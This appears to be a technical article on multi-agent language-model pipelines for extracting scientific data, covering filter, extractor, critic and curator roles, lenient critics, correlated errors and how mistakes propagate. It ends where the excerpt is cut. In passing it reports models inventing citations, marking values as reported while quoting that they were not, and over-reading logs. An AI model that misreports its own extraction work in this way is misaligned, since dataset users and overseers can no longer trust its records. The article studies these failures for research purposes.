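# Multi-agent language-model pipelines with filter, extractor, critic and curator roles: how errors spread and what self-validation catches

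## The four roles and how their work is scored

A multi-agent extraction pipeline turns documents into a structured dataset by passing text through a series of language-model calls, each with its own job. Scientists build such pipelines to collect findings scattered across thousands of papers, such as how large helium bubbles grow in irradiated tungsten, what dose of a chemical kills half the animals in a test, or which genes a study links to a disease. People train predictive models on the dataset or draw conclusions from it, mostly without returning to the papers, so a wrong row can go unnoticed for a long time. Pipelines therefore include checks, and the checker is very often a language model too.

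Four roles recur in these pipelines. A filter selects the documents or passages that enter the pipeline. An extractor turns them into records, each holding one item, such as a value with its unit, conditions and source passage. A critic judges whether a record is right. A curator merges and deduplicates the accepted records and decides what the collection stores.

### Agents, and why builders split the work

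An agent does each of these jobs. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines an agent by its base model (the trained network, such as GPT-4o mini), its system prompt (the standing text that sets its role) and its tools, such as a web search or a Python interpreter. A workflow is then a graph, with agents as its nodes and the flow of messages as its edges. Some researchers use "agent" only for systems in which the model chooses its own next step. Many extraction pipelines are simpler and run their agents in an order the developer fixed in advance.

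*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (Kamatchi Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026) explains why materials scientists moved away from using a single model call to read a paper and return finished records. A paper may give a composition in the results, the synthesis conditions in the supporting information and the measured property in a table, using sample abbreviations that it defines only once. Processing the whole article in one pass combines many small decisions, while splitting it into fixed pieces loses the links between the pieces. Dividing the task among several calls also lets the builder use a cheap model for unit conversion and an expensive one for difficult reading.

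### One paper through the pipeline

Suppose a pharmacology paper reports that 42% of a swallowed dose of a compound reaches the bloodstream in fasted rats and 61% in fed rats.

The filter receives the paper, or often just its abstract or a few passages, along with the criteria for inclusion, and returns a yes or a no. It has to decide before anyone knows which records the paper would yield, and the later agents never receive a rejected paper.

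The extractor receives the text the filter passed and a schema that lists the fields to fill and the units to use. It returns records, each with a compound, a value (42), a unit (percent), a species (rat), a feeding state (fasted) and the sentence that supports them. It has no access to the text the filter dropped. If the pipeline feeds it papers in short windows, it also lacks the rest of the paper, and the line about fasting in the methods section may be in another window.

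The critic receives a record, evidence and instructions for judging. It returns a verdict, sometimes with a reason or a separate verdict for each criterion. If the source gives a fasted and a fed figure and the extractor records only the fasted one, the critic gets one correct record and has nothing to object to. Leaving out something the source states is called an omission. A critic that judges records one at a time cannot find it, but one with the full paper and an instruction to look for gaps might.

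The curator receives accepted records from many papers. It has to recognise that "LiCoO2", "lithium cobalt oxide" and "LCO" are the same material (an example from Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues), standardise units, remove duplicates and resolve conflicts. It usually works from the records alone. If an earlier step dropped the feeding condition, 42% and 61% appear to contradict each other, and a curator that averages them stores 51.5%, which nobody measured.

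### How three systems fill the roles

Real systems rarely have exactly these four agents. *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (Jacobson, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes Elhuyar, a system with close counterparts to the filter and extractor. A human scientist supplies the papers, a question and a definition of a valid data point. The filtering agent asks yes-or-no questions about each paper, such as whether it reports pure tungsten samples. It discards papers without the needed number before extraction, on the reasoning that models make things up less often when answering a yes-or-no question than when extracting a number. The extractor agent then reads the full text of each remaining paper.

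Elhuyar has no separate critic. It repeats the filtering and extraction calls, counts how often the answers agree, drops values with little agreement and sends doubtful ones to a human inspector. In a pilot on tungsten with GPT-4o mini, it extracted 14 data points from 5 of 64 papers. The team checked the points with agreement scores above 3 out of 10 by hand and found them all correct. This is good evidence that the points the pipeline kept are accurate, but it doesn't show how many valid points were discarded.

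*Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Starling, a system built to mine 22.5 million biomedical papers, which produced about 6.3 million records across six tasks. Its filter is a set of database queries designed by three agents. A Proposer, running on GPT-5.4, writes queries that combine required terms with a description of the wanted content. A Validator, running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, reads samples of the text each query includes and excludes, and judges their relevance. An Investigator, also on gpt-oss-120b, studies the errors and suggests changes. The loop stops when the Validator's judgments imply that at least 80% of the matching text is relevant and that at most 15% of a sample of promising but excluded papers are relevant, or when the Proposer reaches a cap on the number of queries. The Proposer also drafts the schema and a plain-language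 definition of a valid record.

Starling's Extractor, on Gemma 4 31B, then goes through the matching text window by window. The critic comes last, after deduplication. This is the Judge, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) that the team trained to reproduce GPT-5.4's verdicts. It grades each record on five pass-or-fail points:

- whether the supporting text is faithful to the paper
- whether the record fits the task
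- whether the named entity is really the subject of the claim
- whether the headline label is right
- whether the core claim agrees with the source

A single failure excludes a record. The Validator grades by the same rubric. Starling has five agents on four models, but none of the agents reconciles conflicting papers. The Extractor accepts each paper's claims as stated, and disagreements between papers remain in the dataset.

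*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) instead describes a system that produces a list of a paper's weaknesses. Four worker agents draft the list. The Extractor copies the limitations that the authors admit, the Analyzer infers limitations they do not admit, the Reviewer writes as an outside referee would, and the Citation agent draws on related papers. A Judge scores the drafts, and a Self-Feedback agent sends weak ones back for another attempt. A Master agent, which acts as the curator, merges the results and labels each item with its origin.

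In each run, the workers and the Master use the same model. The Judge is always GPT-4o mini, so the critic shares the workers' model only when they also use GPT-4o mini. The Judge also consults a reference list of limitations identified by the paper's authors and peer reviewers, which a critic would not have for a paper that had not been reviewed.

Al Azher and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much it helps to split the work among agents. Their main score is the share of the reference limitations that the system's list covers. On the same input, GPT-4o mini covered 49% in a single call and 58% with three worker agents. More agents did not always help. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, covered 66% with three agents and 50% with nine.

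### A role is a prompt

The names of the roles are a poor guide to what the agents do, so it is safer to look at what each agent receives and returns. Al Azher and colleagues' Reviewer writes material for others to check. Starling's Validator acts as a filter while the queries are being developed and as a critic while the schema is being developed. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of scientific agents, uses a different set of categories altogether, namely planner, memory, action space and verifier.

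If the extractor and the critic run on the same model, the system prompt changes what the model attends to and how it answers, but not the facts it learned in training. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tests this by having a single model play all the roles of a same-model workflow in turn, within one conversation. The single model performed about as well as the separate agents on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, mostly with GPT-4o mini. The paper also proves that the two arrangements produce the same distribution of transcripts if the tools and the routing behave predictably and each call gets the same prompt, history and randomness. The condition about history matters for checking, because a builder can choose to hide the extractor's conversation from the critic. None of the benchmarks involved building a dataset, so the result applies to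 extraction only by analogy.

Research on persona prompts, which tell a model to act as a kind of expert, is consistent with this. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the persona could cut performance by almost 30 percentage points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed and cites work in which personas did not reliably improve factual answers. Telling a critic that it is a meticulous curator of biomedical data may make it stricter, but will not add to the model's knowledge of pharmacology.

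### Counting a critic's mistakes

Suppose a pipeline's source papers contain 1,200 records worth extracting. The extractor writes 1,000 records, 900 correct and 100 wrong, and a critic then judges them. The numbers are invented, but the critic's error rates are realistic.

| | Correct records | Wrong records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | 864 | 75 | 939 |
| Critic rejects | 36 | 25 | 61 |
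| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of records that are correct. The critic raises it from 90% after the extractor to 92% (864 of 939). Recall is the share of the records worth having that the pipeline delivers. The critic lowers it from 75% (900 of 1,200) to 72%, because a critic of this kind can remove records but never add any. Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues put the best materials pipelines in the high 80s to mid-90s on both measures. They consider low precision arguably worse than low recall, because wrong entries go unnoticed until someone checks them independently.

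Two more rates measure the critic's errors. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong records that it accepts, here 75 of 100, or 75%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct records that it rejects, here 36 of 900, or 4%.

The critic's overall accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 88.9% (864 plus 25, out of 1,000), even though it lets three in four errors through. A critic that accepted every record would score 90%, because when wrong records are rare, accuracy mostly measures how the critic treats correct ones.

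*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found real critics of this sort. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by students, then judged one another's feedback. Human experts had labelled the output of six of the models. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the items were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. At that share of invalid items, its accuracy works out at about 82%, against 92.5% for accepting everything, so a builder who chose critics by accuracy would pass over the model that rejected the most invalid feedback. These rates come from judging code feedback with models from 2025 and earlier and may differ on other tasks,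 but accuracy hides leniency in any task where errors are rare.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of their success rates on correct items and on wrong items. A critic that accepts everything scores 50% on this measure, the critic in the table scores 60.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about 69%. The average doesn't show whether a critic errs more by accepting wrong items or by rejecting correct ones, so a builder who fears contamination more than lost data will want both rates.

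The critic's pass rate is also a misleading measure of the extractor's output quality. The critic in the table accepts 93.9% of the records, but only 90% are correct. In the extreme case, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, a judge that labels everything correct gives a perfect score regardless of the true accuracy.

### What a critic can share with the extractor

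A critic can share its model, its context, or its source text and instructions with the extractor, even though people often call it independent because it is a separate agent. A builder can change each of these three separately.

When two roles share a model, the same trained network produces the record and the verdict, so if it misinterprets a unit, it may well do so both times. This is called error correlation, the tendency of two agents to be wrong on the same items more often than their separate error rates predict. Starling avoids the simplest form of it because its Extractor and Judge come from different developers. But the Judge was trained on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which is also the Proposer and wrote the schema and most of the task definitions. The Judge is therefore probably less independent about what counts as a valid record than its name and weights suggest.

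When the critic shares a context with the extractor, it reads the conversation in which the extractor did its work, including any justification the extractor gave. The single-model arrangement in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* shares context by design, adding each new role's prompt to the end of one running history. The alternative is a fresh context, a new session that contains only what the builder puts there. Elhuyar's agents generally share one model, but each gets its own prompt and information.

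Sharing source text between roles is easier to overlook. Starling's Judge receives the record, the rubric and the supporting text, which comes from the Extractor. The paper is not among the Judge's listed inputs, yet under the rubric the Judge must assess whether the supporting text is faithful to the paper. If the Extractor drops a qualifying clause from that text, the record will still agree with it, and the Judge will have little evidence of the omission. Ordinary code that compares the supporting text with the paper could catch some of these cases.

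Shared instructions can also spread errors, even between different models. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) used one model to answer questions about videos (LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B) and another to judge the answers (Llama 3.1 8B), and gave both the same four worked examples, each with a "yes" or "no" verdict. On 200 test items, the answers were identical whichever examples were used, so any change in the verdicts came from the judge. With two "yes" and two "no" examples, the judge wrongly accepted 33 to 40 answers and wrongly rejected 36 to 42. With three "yes" and one "no", it wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected 7. The annotators' consensus was that 87 of the answers were wrong, so the false acceptance rate rose from between 38% and 46% to 76%. Three "no" examples and one "yes" did not produce a matching shift towards rejection. The study tested only one set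 of four with mostly "yes" examples, and its mix of question types also differed from the others, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Runs with a single example showed an effect in the same direction.

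## What the filter and the extractor get wrong

A filter does much more harm by excluding a relevant paper than by admitting an irrelevant one. No later agent can recover an excluded paper, but if an irrelevant one gets through, the extractor may find nothing to record, or the critic may reject what the extractor writes. Most measurements of these mistakes come from systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question under fixed rules. Reviewers start by screening the titles and abstracts of thousands of papers to decide which to keep. Researchers now give the same abstracts to language models and score the answers against the reviewers' decisions.

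For a filter, recall is the share of relevant papers that it keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that it rejects.

### Screening with a single model

Rewording a filter's prompt can make it keep more relevant papers but reject fewer irrelevant ones, or the reverse. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) tested 515 prompts on three open models from 2024 (two sizes of Llama 3 and Mistral Large) and compared the results with four published medical reviews. On average the models kept 83.6% of the relevant papers but rejected only 38.6% of the irrelevant ones. Short prompts with little detail about the review raised recall, the share of relevant papers kept. Including the review's selection criteria raised F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

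The prompts with the best F1 had a recall of 72.2% and a specificity of 66.1%. Adam and colleagues estimate that these prompts would save a review team more than eight weeks if nobody rechecked the rejected papers. The team would also lose over a quarter of the relevant papers, and the estimate includes the time saved by not reading them.

Newer models have improved screening only slightly. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) compared eight recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven older ones from the time of GPT-4o. They tested the models on a sample of 1,726 papers from 24 software engineering reviews and scored each model by its correlation with the reviewers' decisions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.347 for the older models and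 0.365 for the newer ones. Scores varied more between reviews than between models.

The task itself may explain part of the ceiling. Some selection criteria can't be judged from an abstract, and the human decisions used as the answer key contain mistakes. Huotala and colleagues also ran most of the new models at a low reasoning setting, although their earlier work had found little benefit from a higher one. Rewriting unclear criteria raised recall slightly.

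Results elsewhere vary widely. Among the studies that Huotala and colleagues summarise, one in health technology assessment reported 100% recall with a specificity of 85.6% to 93%, while another, on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane medical reviews, found recall of 32% to 72% for GPT-5.1. A builder therefore can't rely on a recall figure from another topic and has to measure recall on the pipeline's own documents.

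### Excluding only on a unanimous vote

One way to protect recall is to ask several models and drop a paper only if all of them reject it. In *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews*, Joos, Keim and Fischer (2025) tried this on 8,323 papers from a keyword search for a survey of network visualisation in virtual and augmented reality. Human reviewers had found 88 of the papers relevant. The table gives results for some of the 13 models, all available in autumn 2025, and for several groups of these models.

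| Screener | Relevant papers lost (of 88) | Irrelevant papers kept (of 8,235) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 140 |
| These three, dropping only if unanimous | 0 | 166 |
| Five commercial models, same rule | 0 | 183 |
| Five larger open models, same rule | 0 | 382 |
| All 13 models, same rule | 0 | 653 |
| Three small open models, same rule | 6 | 426 |

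Each extra model can keep a relevant paper that the others would discard, but it can also let through irrelevant ones. In this case the extra models added little reading. The best trio leaves a person 254 papers to read, compared with 138 after GPT-5 alone and 8,323 with no filter. But Joos and colleagues picked that trio using the same labels on which they scored it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a new topic. Even without that problem, losing none of 88 papers is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3%.

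Requiring a unanimous vote to reject a paper helps less when the models make the same mistakes. The three small models lost 16, 8 and 32 relevant papers on their own. If their mistakes had been unrelated, a unanimous vote would have lost about half a paper on average. It lost six, so the models tended to reject the same relevant papers. Joos and colleagues read the explanations from one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it often interpreted the abstract correctly but applied the criteria too strictly. For example, it rejected a paper that displayed gene networks in virtual reality because the paper was mainly about genomics.

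The prompt had instructed the models to discard a paper when in doubt. Reversing that instruction cut the number of relevant papers Llama 3.1 8B wrongly discarded from 16 to 8, but raised its false inclusions from 98 to 176. The loosest prompt discarded no relevant papers, but it let in 3,956 irrelevant ones, nearly half of the total.

In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026), three models include or exclude a paper only if they all agree, and a person decides the rest. On six datasets, with models from 2024 and earlier, the models agreed on 57% to 85% of the abstracts. Recall on those abstracts ranged from 85% to 100%, and specificity from 72% to 100%. At the low end of recall, all three models had rejected 15% of the relevant papers on which they agreed. People screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts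 at the start to test the models and then read only the disputed ones, so they would miss most of the wrongly rejected papers. Huotala and colleagues likewise note that the high agreement among the models they tested could mean that the models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes.

A filter can also rank papers instead of discarding them. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) averaged the scores of several inexpensive models across 28 medical reviews with 66,622 papers. For reviews of treatments, reading from the top of the ranking would find 95% of the relevant papers with 61% less work than reading in random order. For reviews of diagnostic tests, it would take 68% less work. These savings are partly theoretical, because a reviewer would need to know how many relevant papers remain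 unread in order to stop at 95%.

If the first agent searches for papers itself, it may also admit some that don't exist. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports on seven research agents that looked for older articles on calcium binding in a heart protein. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 distinct citations and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. The other five, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented none.

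### Six kinds of extraction error

The extractor has more ways to go wrong. Take again the paper that reports that 42% of a dose reaches the bloodstream in fasted rats and 61% in fed rats. Its records could contain any of these errors:

- an invented value, such as a figure for dogs, which the paper never tested
- a wrong value, such as 24% in place of 42%
- a right value attached to the wrong item, such as 61% for the fasted rats
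- an omission, such as the fasted figure without the fed one
- an altered quotation, in which the supporting sentence has lost or changed some words
- over-reading, such as a claim that the authors recommend taking the drug with food, backed by a genuine quotation of the two figures

Studies divide errors up differently, and few measure all six. The best evidence is on omissions and invented values.

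### Omissions usually outnumber inventions

In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 extract data from 36 studies used in a Japanese sepsis guideline. The models did fairly well on background information, such as study design and participants, where 82% to 92% of the entries had no error. They did worse on outcomes such as deaths. In the first session, with the standard prompt, the errors among 208 outcome entries were as follows.

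| Model | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 62 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 | 5 | 1 |

The models invented at most 1% of the outcome values and left out between 12.5% and 65%. The "incorrect" column combines wrong numbers with values from the wrong treatment group or time point, so it doesn't show how common each error was. One model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, invented values more often in the background data, in 11 of 504 entries.

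A much smaller model shows the same imbalance. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on extracting the settings of computer simulations of materials. Missed values outnumbered false ones by about eleven to one across 25 papers labelled by an expert.

Some of the false values came from the schema, which required an entry in every field, so the model filled gaps with standard defaults. These defaults are hard to spot in a dataset because many papers would have reported the same values. In 5.7% of cases, the model marked a value as reported but supplied a quotation stating that the authors had not reported it.

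Omissions are the most common extraction error on some datasets but not on others. *ArticleMiner* (2026) describes a system that extracts numerical results under a fixed schema. With Claude Sonnet, omissions made up 92.1% of its errors on DiSCoMaT, a benchmark of tables from materials science. On two other datasets, ChemTables and MLTables, more than half of the errors were extra values that the answer key did not contain. An extra value may be a real number that the task did not ask for rather than an invented one.

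Shares of errors can also mislead, because a system can make fewer omissions even when they are a larger share of its errors. On DiSCoMaT, omissions made up 92.1% of *ArticleMiner*'s 1,721 errors, or about 1,590, compared with 75.5% of the 2,697 errors Sonnet made when given a prompt with a few examples, or about 2,040. *ArticleMiner*'s share was higher because it had removed so many other errors. Its validation step could not supply records that the extractor had never proposed.

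The expert answers used to score a model can be incomplete too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of papers on microbes and cancer, models rarely invented anything when they had a structured template and explicit criteria. They often added points that an individual expert had missed but the source paper supported. A strict comparison with that expert would have counted those additions as errors.

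### Right values, wrong items

A scientific record usually joins several facts, and the combination can be false even when each fact is correct. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and four open models on 52 papers from five sciences. Average F1 was about 65 when the models extracted a single field, such as the sample size or the statistical method, but fell to about 43 when they had to join fields into one record, such as a population with its own sample size.

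Tan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to faulty joining, but unrelated errors in the individual fields could also explain a good part of it. If a model gets each of two fields right about 65% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, it gets both right about 42% of the time. The cause matters less to someone building a dataset, because a single wrong field makes the whole record wrong. The scores are averages over five models. Three have at least 31 billion parameters, one has only 9 billion, and GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so the best current models may do considerably better.

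Document layout causes many of these errors. *HERMES* (2026), a multi-agent system for long geoscience documents, had to handle fossil descriptions that continued across a page break, samples whose data were split across tables, and names garbled by text-recognition software. An extractor that reads one page or table at a time is unlikely to join such pieces correctly.

Strong models also make extraction errors. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro extracting a cancer trial's survival results by patient subgroup in a single call. Only 55.6% of the cells were right. Eight of the 12 rows contained at least one error and two were missing. A multi-agent system running on the same model recovered the whole table, so the model was capable of extracting the data. This is one table chosen to illustrate the problem, so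 it can't be used to estimate a general error rate.

An extractor can attach a fact to the wrong paper. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to list what a programmer would have to implement to reproduce each of 30 machine-learning papers. Human reviewers then checked every candidate item, rejecting about 17% and revising many more.

Some of the rejected candidates described earlier methods that the paper only cited. In one theoretical paper, reviewers deleted 6 of 12 candidates, including a sampling procedure that the paper had explicitly taken from earlier work. The agents had copied the mathematics correctly. Hu and colleagues call extracting such borrowed methods the most consequential failure. It is also hard to prevent, because papers describe their own methods and other people's in the same notation.

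The reviewers also found omissions, especially in appendices. Hu and colleagues publish detailed counts for five papers that illustrate different problems. Reviewers deleted 15 of the 116 candidates from these papers and added 19 that the agents had missed. Checking only the agents' own list would have found the deletions but none of the additions.

### Reading too much into a passage

Other rejected candidates in SA-Bench were results. For SAM 2, an image segmentation model, the agents listed accuracy scores as though a programmer should build them in. The scores were all in the paper, but the agents mistook reported results for implementation requirements.

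Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, measured over-reading on a much larger scale. They collected 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents, and used GPT-5.4 to extract every episode in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. They told the model to include direct quotations and their positions in the conversation in each record, and to miss an episode rather than report a doubtful one.

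The extractor still produced many false records. The researchers read 100 of them and found two recurring problems. First, the extractor recorded a conflict when it judged an action by the coding agent to be wrong, although the developer had not complained. For example, it might record that the agent should have asked before acting when the developer had never expressed that wish. Second, it drew conclusions about events outside the log, such as that the agent had never done a task when it could have done so without the log showing it.

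Tang and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 judge, in a second pass, whether each record's evidence supported its claim. It kept 16,118 of 29,896 records (53.9%). It attributed 42% of the rejected records to the extractor's expectations and 58% to gaps in the log. The largest category, at 36%, was claims that an agent had not done something it might have done out of view.

Two human experts checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be genuine. All the quotations in the 200 records matched the original conversations word for word, including those in the about 14 records that were false.

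The second pass was clearly useful, but how much it removed depended heavily on its prompt. In one test, it kept 56% of the records with the full prompt and 74% without the researchers' list of typical mistakes. Of 30 extra records it kept without the list, 27 were false. The 93% also describes only the records that survived. Experts who looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions gave an average coverage score of 1.77 out of 2, which suggests that the two passes together lost few genuine episodes.

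The rejection rates in the two studies, 17% and 46%, are not directly comparable, because people made the decisions in SA-Bench and a model made them in the coding study. The tasks also differ, because an extractor can read a learning rate in a paper but often has to infer a developer's displeasure. I expect over-reading to be a bigger problem when a schema includes fields for intentions, causes or quality, though neither study tests this.

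### Two extractors on the same paper

Human review teams often have two people extract the same data and compare their answers. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model extracted 48 fields from each of eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients, for a total of 384. Both models were fully correct in 315 of them (82%).

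The abstract also states that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the counts in the paper's table add up to 339 (88.3%). That leaves 45 fields in which neither model was fully correct.

GPT-5.2 gave wrong or incomplete answers in 56 fields and Gemini in 58. Both did so in 45 fields, which is 80% of the fields where GPT-5.2 fell short. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have overlapped in only about eight or nine. Many of the shared errors were small omissions, because under the strict marking an answer with the right average but no range counted as only partly correct. A team that used a second extractor as a check and reviewed only the fields where the two models disagreed would catch faulty answers that differed from each other, but would miss any fault on which the models agreed.

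In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to extract 21 fields from 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations. Average accuracy was 78% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-5, and accuracy on individual fields ranged from 32% to 100%. In some fields the models agreed with each other but not with the human dataset, and Cinar and colleagues suggest that the human data may be wrong there.

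That is plausible, because the two people who originally read each paper agreed only 74% of the time before a third settled their differences. But the same pattern would appear if two models from the same developer misread a question in the same way. Someone has to go back to the papers to find out which explanation is right, because the agreement rates are consistent with both.

### Which errors leave a trace

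How easy it is to find an error later depends on what the record contains. The table covers the case where every record comes with a supporting quotation, and its entries are judgments based on the cases above.

| Error | Visible in the record alone? | Visible with the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | Often, if the quotation lacks the value | Yes, though it takes a search to be sure |
| Wrong value | Yes, if the quotation contains the right one | Yes |
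| Right value, wrong item | Rarely | Yes, with the headings and nearby text |
| Altered quotation | Rarely | Yes, by comparing the wording |
| Over-reading | Often, to a reader who compares claim and quotation | Yes, unless the claim concerns events the source doesn't cover |
| Omission | No | Only by looking for what is missing |
| Wrongly excluded paper | No record exists | Only if someone reopens the rejected paper |

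Requiring a quotation makes several errors easier to find, and a strong model's quotations may be reliable, as they were in the coding study. But a record can be false even when its quotation is genuine. If the extractor copies a number from the wrong row of a table, the number will match the quotation, and a reader can find the mistake only by checking the row heading. The borrowed sampling procedure in SA-Bench would have passed a quotation check for the same reason.

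Omissions are the most common error in several of these studies, and they leave nothing in the extracted record to check. A critic with the full paper could still find them, although critics are poor at this. A paper that the filter wrongly excluded is harder to recover, because its only trace is an entry in the filter's list of rejected papers. Builders who don't keep that list can't check a sample of it for mistakes.

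## How an error passes from one agent to the next

The number of wrong records that reach the dataset depends both on how often the filter and extractor make mistakes and on whether later agents remove those mistakes, copy them or build on them.

### Multiplying the success rates

The simplest model treats a pipeline as a chain of n steps that each succeed independently with probability p. The result is right only if every step succeeds, which happens with probability pⁿ. If each step is 95% reliable, the result is right 81% of the time with four steps, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty.

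The formula assumes that the steps fail independently and that no later step repairs an earlier failure. Real pipelines break both assumptions.

Errors are rarely independent, because some papers are harder than others. A badly scanned table makes a mistake more likely at every step that reads it. Suppose two steps are each right on 90% of papers. Both are right on 81% if their errors are unrelated, but on 90% if they fail on the same papers, so pⁿ is too low when errors overlap. But if one of the two steps is a check, the overlap does harm, because the check fails on the papers that need it. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models failing on the same inputs. They describe the risk but don't measure it.

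Agents also often repair errors, at least when they can revise their answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several open-weight models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates (35%), but failures to correct an error appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones.

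Part of that last gap follows by definition, since a debate that ends on a wrong answer has not recovered. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative, because they mean that a reasoning error somewhere in the debate hardly predicted the outcome. An extraction pipeline has fewer chances to repair an error, because each agent usually handles a record once, and a critic that can only accept or reject records can't correct a wrong one.

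### Following 10,000 papers

The formula also treats all failures alike, although a dataset can have missing records or wrong ones. To illustrate the difference, suppose a search returns 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 are relevant and contain one record each.

- The filter keeps 95% of the relevant papers and 2% of the irrelevant ones.
- The extractor writes a correct record for 90% of the relevant papers it receives and a wrong one for the other 10%. It also writes one spurious record for every irrelevant paper.
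- The critic rejects 60% of the wrong records and 5% of the correct ones.

| After | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (counting papers) | 950 | 180 | 84.1% | 95.0% |
| Extractor | 855 | 275 | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| Critic | 812 | 110 | 88.1% | 81.2% |

A record has to pass all three stages, so recall equals 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, which is the simple model with a different p for each step. Precision falls when the extractor makes mistakes and rises when the critic removes them, so it doesn't follow the same rule.

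Of the 110 wrong records that remain, 72 come from irrelevant papers that the filter let through and 38 from relevant papers that the extractor misread. Irrelevant papers cause most of the errors even though the filter rejects 98% of them, because they outnumber relevant papers nine to one. The next table shows the results of changing one agent at a time.

| Change | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
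| None | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| Filter keeps 1% of irrelevant papers | 91.7% | 81.2% |
| Filter keeps 99% of relevant and 4% of irrelevant papers | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| Extractor is right on 95% of relevant papers | 90.4% | 85.7% |
| Critic rejects 80% of wrong records | 93.7% | 81.2% |
| Critic rejects 25% of wrong records | 79.7% | 81.2% |

A better critic gives the largest gain in precision here, but only a better filter or extractor can raise recall above the 85.5% reached after extraction. A better extractor improves both measures, because each misreading it avoids replaces a wrong record with a correct one.

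The filter in the example is much better than some real ones. In Adam and colleagues' study, the screening prompts with the best F1 kept 72.2% of relevant papers and rejected 66.1% of irrelevant ones. With those rates and the same extractor and critic, the dataset would contain about 617 correct records and 1,249 wrong ones. This is a worst case, because a real extractor would find nothing to record in many of the irrelevant papers.

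The critic's 60% catch rate is an average, and the rate can differ widely between kinds of error. A critic that catches 80% of the spurious records and only 22% of the misread ones also leaves 110 wrong records, but 74 of them are now misread values from relevant papers. Those are harder to notice later, because they have the right subject, unit and format. The example also gives every paper the same chance of error at each stage. If the papers that are hard for the extractor are also hard for the critic, more than 110 wrong records will remain.

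### How much of an error each agent passes on

A stage attenuates error if its output contains less error than its input, and amplifies error if its output contains more. The critic in the example attenuates error by cutting the share of wrong records from 24% to 12%. Amplification is most likely where one agent's decision applies to the whole collection. If the agent that drafts the schema defines a field wrongly, the extractor can repeat the mistake in every record.

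Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a way to measure this for each agent, called REPA. It has four steps:

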